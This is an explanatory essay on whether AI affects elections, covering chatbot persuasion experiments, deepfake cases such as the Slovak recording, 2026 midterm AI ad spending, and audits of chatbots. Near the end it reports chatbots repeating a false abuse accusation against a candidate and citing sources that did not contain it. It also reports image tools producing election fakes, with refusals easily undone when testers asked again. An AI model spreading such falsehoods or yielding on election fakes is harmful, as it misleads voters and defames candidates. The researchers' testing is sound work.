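Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave AI a harder test by comparing it with human persuaders who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and in a separate experiment it raised more than three times as much money for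 charity as they did.

The advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced almost 300 words in less than a second. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was barely related to whether they felt the other side had made things up.

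These results are hard to reconcile with the view that persuasion is equally difficult for everyone. But when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

Measuring people's opinions on a scale also doesn't show how they will vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that chatbots could get people to sign petitions and donate money, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the ones that got people to act.

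### Getting voters to talk to a chatbot

All of these studies paid people to take part, and Simon and Altay doubt that we can learn much about real campaigns from forced exposure. "Forced" is slightly too strong for the British study, in which participants could stop after two exchanges and keep their fee, and went on for seven on average. But they had still signed up for a paid survey. Nobody appears to have published a field experiment testing a persuasive chatbot on voters during a campaign.

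In a small exercise, Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for political conversations with a chatbot. They spent about $200 on Meta ads and got 55 conversations. They then ran an ad offering $1 to anyone who would talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video ads. That result depends on their assumption that chatbots would keep all of their survey effect in the real world, while ads would keep only 1 percent of theirs. They were open about this, and chose 1 percent because it was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they had surveyed. The median answer was 14 percent, and at that rate ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

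A simple calculation shows why reach matters so much:

average shift in the electorate = share of voters reached × average shift among those reached

Suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves opinion by 4 points, roughly what Lin and colleagues found, and 1 voter in 100 has one. The electorate's average then moves by 0.01 × 4 = 0.04 points, or about 0.013 after a month if only a third of the effect lasts. A chatbot optimized for persuasion, with an estimated effect of 15.9 points, would still move the average by only 0.16 points. Getting 10 voters in 100 to talk to the original chatbot would move it by 0.4.

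A shift of 0.04 points could still matter in an extremely close race, especially if a campaign reached mostly undecided voters. But opposing campaigns could use chatbots too, and people who agree to discuss politics with a chatbot may not be undecided.

Campaigns may also find better ways to start conversations than buying ads. Hackenburg and colleagues note that American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Texts can reach people who would never click on an ad for a chatbot, but it is unclear whether many of them would stay for close to the 14 minutes typical of the 2026 experiments.

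### Chatbots people already use

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, including about politics, without anyone paying for their attention, whereas the reach argument depends on voters having to be brought to the chatbot. In a 2025 survey of 46 markets that Simon and Altay cite, 7 percent of people used AI to get news. If conversations moved 7 percent of voters by 4 points, the average would shift by 0.28 points, seven times as much as in the earlier example.

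But that would only happen if all the conversations pushed people in the same direction. The chatbots in the experiments were told to argue for one side, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about an election get an answer that isn't meant to persuade them. It therefore matters who could give the answers a consistent slant.

A political party could try to pay an AI company to let it send tailored messages through the company's chatbot. Simon and Altay wrote in July 2025 that no AI company had said it intended to allow this. They expected legal obstacles in many countries and thought most users would dislike unsolicited political messages. Company policy is a weaker safeguard than the difficulty of reaching people, because it can change much faster than voters' habits. They acknowledge that Facebook gave campaigns this kind of help in the past, at least to some degree.

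The company that runs the chatbot could also slant it, for example by deciding which positions it will argue for. There is some evidence for Simon and Altay's view that users would resist this. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. But this protects people only from a slant they notice. Simon and Altay also suggested that chatbots might have less influence because people know they are artificial, but the evidence so far is against this. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI made no difference to its influence, either immediately or five weeks later.

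A slant could also arise by accident. In a comment on the study by Lin and colleagues, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warned that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'" and so spread more errors on one side than the other. The models in that study were acting as advocates, so the result doesn't show that ordinary answers about candidates are equally lopsided.

People also use chatbots repeatedly, while most of the experiments tested a single conversation on each issue. Frequent use might renew an effect that would otherwise fade within months, or it might add very little, as eight months of advertising did. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions researchers still need to test.

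## The elections of 2024 and 2026 as a test

Experiments on paid participants can't show what AI does to a real election, but more than 60 countries held national votes in 2024. Simon and colleagues had predicted modest effects, while others expected much worse. Tuquero (2023), in *How generative AI could help foreign adversaries influence U.S. elections*, reported experts' warnings that foreign governments would run cheaper and more effective influence operations and imitate candidates. A month later, experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

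Some of these warnings were about whether people would use AI to interfere in elections, and others about whether it would change who won. People were already using it in January 2024, when voters got phone calls just before the New Hampshire primary in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them to "save your vote" for November. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), the fake audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make. Robocalls are also cheap, so they are an exception to the argument that distributing disinformation is more expensive than making it. Biden still won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

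In October, the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that few deepfakes had had the impact people feared and that most were treated more like memes than evidence. In December, Tuquero (2024) set out to explain in *'Not the AI election'* why AI had not defined the American campaign. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that had warned about AI, agreed in *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* that the worst cases had not happened, though it thought deepfakes were eroding trust in elections.

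### What researchers counted

In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported that they had identified AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections from January 2023 onward. They saw no clear sign that the results differed from what polls had led people to expect. The 112 appear to include elections due later in 2024, so the share with interference is probably too low.

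In September 2024, Simon, Altay and Keegan McBride, an Oxford researcher on technology and government, relied on this count in *AI's impact on elections is being overblown*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that the early evidence fitted what researchers already knew about how hard it is to persuade large numbers of people. They also thought the attention to AI distracted from older threats to elections, such as voter disenfranchisement, intimidation of election officials and politicians who lie.

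In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case in a database compiled by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Some campaigns, for example, had used AI to improve their own material, and Venezuelan journalists had used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each deceptive case, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database used a hired actor and no AI.

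This is good evidence that AI was rarely essential to the deceptions people noticed. It is weaker evidence about volume, because a few hundred dollars is little to spend on one fake but adds up over a thousand. Still, no flood of AI fakes appeared in 2024, at least where anyone looked. Kapoor and Narayanan cited the News Literacy Project, an American education group, which found cheapfakes about seven times as often as AI content in its collection of election misinformation.

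Meta similarly reported in December 2024 that, across major elections in the United States, India, the European Union and elsewhere, AI content made up less than 1 percent of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checking partners rated. Meta had an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers rate only a small part of what people post. Still, the true share would have to be many times higher for AI content to have dominated.

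In 2025, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of researchers based in Switzerland, reported on 50 countries that had held competitive national elections in 2024. It found that people had used generative AI in the elections of 80 percent of these countries, and it counted 215 incidents. Candidates and parties were behind about a quarter of the incidents. The panel judged AI's role harmful in roughly seven out of ten incidents.

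The panel's figure of 80 percent is much higher than 19 elections out of 112 because the panel counted any use of AI, including a candidate translating a speech, and covered the whole of 2024. A single incident was enough for a country to be counted, however few people it reached. The panel's figure shows that AI use became normal very quickly, but it doesn't measure effects, so it doesn't conflict with the claim that they were modest.

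### What the counts miss

These counts include only detected fakes, and the Atlantic Council thought there were almost certainly foreign operations that nobody had yet discovered. The counts may miss messages in private groups, but they are less likely to miss a deepfake capable of swinging a national election, because a fake that reaches millions of voters is hard to hide from journalists.

Comparing election results with polls is a poor way to look for small effects. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018) found that thousands of American state-level polls missed the result by about 3.5 points on average. An error that size would hide the effect of a fake that moved 1 voter in 100, which can be enough to decide a close race. If a fake spreads a month before the vote, the final polls also already reflect its effect, so the result will match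 them even if the fake changed many votes. The comparison can therefore rule out little more than a large swing in the last few days.

AI can also do harm without changing any votes. In December 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a research group that studies disinformation, found more than 35,000 mentions of fake sexual images of members of Congress on deepfake websites. The images depicted 25 women and one man. Images like these could drive women out of politics, a harm that election results would not show. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election misinformation, and that AI-supported conspiracy theories contribute to the problem.

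The skeptics don't dispute this kind of harm, but it makes the claim that AI didn't change the result less reassuring than it sounds.

### The Slovak recording

An audio recording posted online two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 2023 became the standard example of a deepfake that swung a vote. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both said it was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Progressive Slovakia then lost to Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

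People understandably connected the recording to Progressive Slovakia's loss. The recording came out during the 48-hour silence that Slovak law imposes before a vote, when the media and politicians could not easily rebut it. Exit polls had also put the party ahead, but it finished with 18 percent to Smer's 23.

The exit polls, however, are weaker evidence than they seem. Pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so anyone the recording had turned against Šimečka would have reported voting for someone else. If the exit polls overstated his support, the recording can't explain the error. Polls from before the recording don't help much either, because the two parties were close and pollsters disagreed about which was ahead.

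To put Smer first, the recording would have had to move about 2.5 percent of all voters directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or roughly one in eight of those who would otherwise have voted for Progressive Slovakia. If those voters stayed home or chose other parties instead, it would have had to put off about twice as many. Coming first also didn't settle who would govern, because Fico needed the support of third-placed Hlas, which had enough seats to put the other side in power.

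Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik examined the case in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), which appeared in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, the same journal as the 2023 article. They thought the focus on AI hid more important causes. Many Slovaks already distrusted their institutions and were receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Slovak politicians spread much of it themselves, and over the years they had made people more receptive to a recording about a stolen election.

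The recording may still have lost Šimečka some votes, and nobody has a good way to find out how many. But almost the only evidence that it decided the election is that he lost after it circulated.

Ireland had a similar scare in October 2025. Days before its presidential election, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ showed Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, announcing her withdrawal. Meta removed the video within hours, and Connolly won with 63 percent of the vote. Her margin was nearly half a million votes, so she would still have become president if the video had lost her 100,000. Her win therefore doesn't show that the video had no effect, although people often have cases like this in mind when they say deepfakes don't work.

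### Advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) repeated the old warnings, this time for the American midterms of November 2026. There was much more AI-generated content than before, and campaigns had openly paid for a lot of it.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted ads as AI-made if they carried an AI disclaimer, the press had reported them as AI-made, or its own staff had flagged and checked them. By May it had found 33 such ads, with about $20 million spent on them. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported 164 ads and almost $80 million by early September. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and $137 million by October 11. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns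 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups sponsored 90 percent of the ads.

The multiple is so large mainly because the Wesleyan researchers had found less than $50,000 of such spending in 2024. The dollar figure is an estimate of what sponsors paid to show the ads, and making them with AI may have cost very little. An ad's full spending counts even if AI supplied only a single stock shot. The researchers stress that they must have missed some ads, since no federal law requires a label. More than 70 percent of the ads they had found by October had none. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. In 2025 the tracking firm AdImpact projected about $10.8 billion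 of political advertising for the whole cycle, which would put the AI ads at less than 2 percent of the total.

Many of the AI ads were jokes. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed Spencer Pratt, a Los Angeles mayoral candidate, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. Both men lost. Other ads showed opponents saying things they had never said. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving an invented speech about God and gender. PolitiFact reported that a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six AI ads over several days mocking Talarico.

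Talarico and other Democrats won. Javaid (2026), in the NPR article *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, described bruising Republican losses up and down the ballot. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try.

### Why losing doesn't show that the ads failed

To know what an ad did, we need to know how the same race would have gone without it. Suppose a candidate would have lost by 6 points without an AI ad. The candidate loses by 4 if the ad narrows the margin by 2 points, and by 8 if it drives away enough voters to widen the margin by 2. Someone who saw only the result would think the ad failed in both cases, even though it helped in the first.

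The 2026 results are especially hard to interpret because Republicans ran nearly all the AI ads. They also held the presidency, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterms. Anything that hurt Republican candidates in general, such as an unpopular president or a weak economy, would make the ads look ineffective. Campaigns also spend most on close races and attack the opponents who worry them, so Talarico may have been one of the most deepfaked candidates because he was likely to do well.

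Political scientists have ways around this for ordinary ads. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared neighboring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they lay in different television markets. They found that ads win votes and have much larger effects in lower-profile races than in presidential ones. This is a reason not to assume that ads in midterm races have no effect. Nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for the AI ads of 2026.

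Even that design would measure the effect of the ad, not of the AI in it. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to show some voters an AI ad and similar voters a conventional one with the same message. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds*, a trade magazine article by Greenwood (2026), describes the closest study so far, in which consumers were more likely to prefer human-made ads. But people can be influenced by an ad they dislike. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, similarly told *Fortune* that voters may recognize an ad as AI and still absorb its false claims.

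An election result can't fully support the NPR headline. AI advertising didn't rescue the party that relied on it most, which is evidence against the idea that AI gives whoever uses it an overwhelming advantage, but that was always the least plausible version of the worry.

### Open advertising and covert fakes

The AI ads also don't test the main fear of 2023, which was mostly about deception by people who hide their identity. When a campaign puts its name on an ad, voters know who is speaking and can discount it, and the opponent knows whom to answer. Talarico responded to the Paxton ad by saying that he had tried to ban deepfakes by law. Viewers are unlikely to take the depiction of Spencer Pratt as Batman literally. The invented speech is closer to disinformation, because a viewer who missed the joke could think Talarico had said those things. But it was still an attack ad, a form familiar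 to voters, with a known sponsor and a paid-for audience.

Talarico was also the target of a covert fake video. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes the video, which was probably made with AI and falsely accused him of sexual abuse. It appeared on October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, and drew more than 850,000 views on X in its first day, before the platform suspended the account that posted it. The research firm Graphika and others traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that had spread a similar lie in 2024 about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

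The morning after the video appeared, chatbots began repeating its false claim. When NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated it. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. The chatbots probably made this mistake because no reliable source had yet written about the accusation, so they found little besides the false claim.

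Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council's article, concludes that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as make it. If she is right, this is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's distribution argument, because a chatbot answer is free to the propagandist and may seem more trustworthy than a post from an unknown account. Brandt also says the chatbots reached a much broader audience than a social media post could, but no count of users supports that. NewsGuard typed in the question itself, and most voters who had never heard the accusation would have had no reason to ask it.

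### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center tested chatbots more systematically between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the researchers took false claims, such as those about rigged machines and noncitizen voting, from election deniers' social media feeds and put them to six chatbots. None endorsed the claims, even under pressure, but the chatbots did make smaller mistakes. Claude, for instance, correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

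This result is better than many people would have predicted in 2023, and it seems at odds with the Talarico case. The difference is probably due to how long each falsehood had been around. Journalists and courts have been debunking claims about voting machines since 2020, so models have plenty of reliable material to draw on, while the Talarico accusation was less than a day old.

The tools did much worse with images, audio and video. Every tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a person stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognize the fakes as AI-made, even when they had generated the images. Some refusals were easy to undo. The video and image tool Runway replaced the ballots in one scene with ordinary mail, and Gemini put the ballots back when the researchers asked.

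In October, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) repeated the image tests on six generators and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now answered these requests with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI, which had refused in April to make a fake executive order on mail voting, now produced one with some garbled text. A new California law requires companies to put digital labels in AI images, but *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found that most chatbots don't look for them.

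These tests show what images the tools will make, but not whether large numbers of voters saw such images. The tools' failure to recognize fakes may matter more, because people who are unsure about a picture increasingly ask a chatbot, and a confident wrong answer could make them more certain that a fake is real.

Few Americans used chatbots for information about the election. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which 8 percent of adults said they had done so. They also cite an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that most answers about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish. If everyone in that 8 percent had asked one such question, between 0.4 and 0.6 percent of all adults would have got a wrong answer. That is more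 than a million people, though many of the errors would have been harmless and some people would have checked elsewhere.
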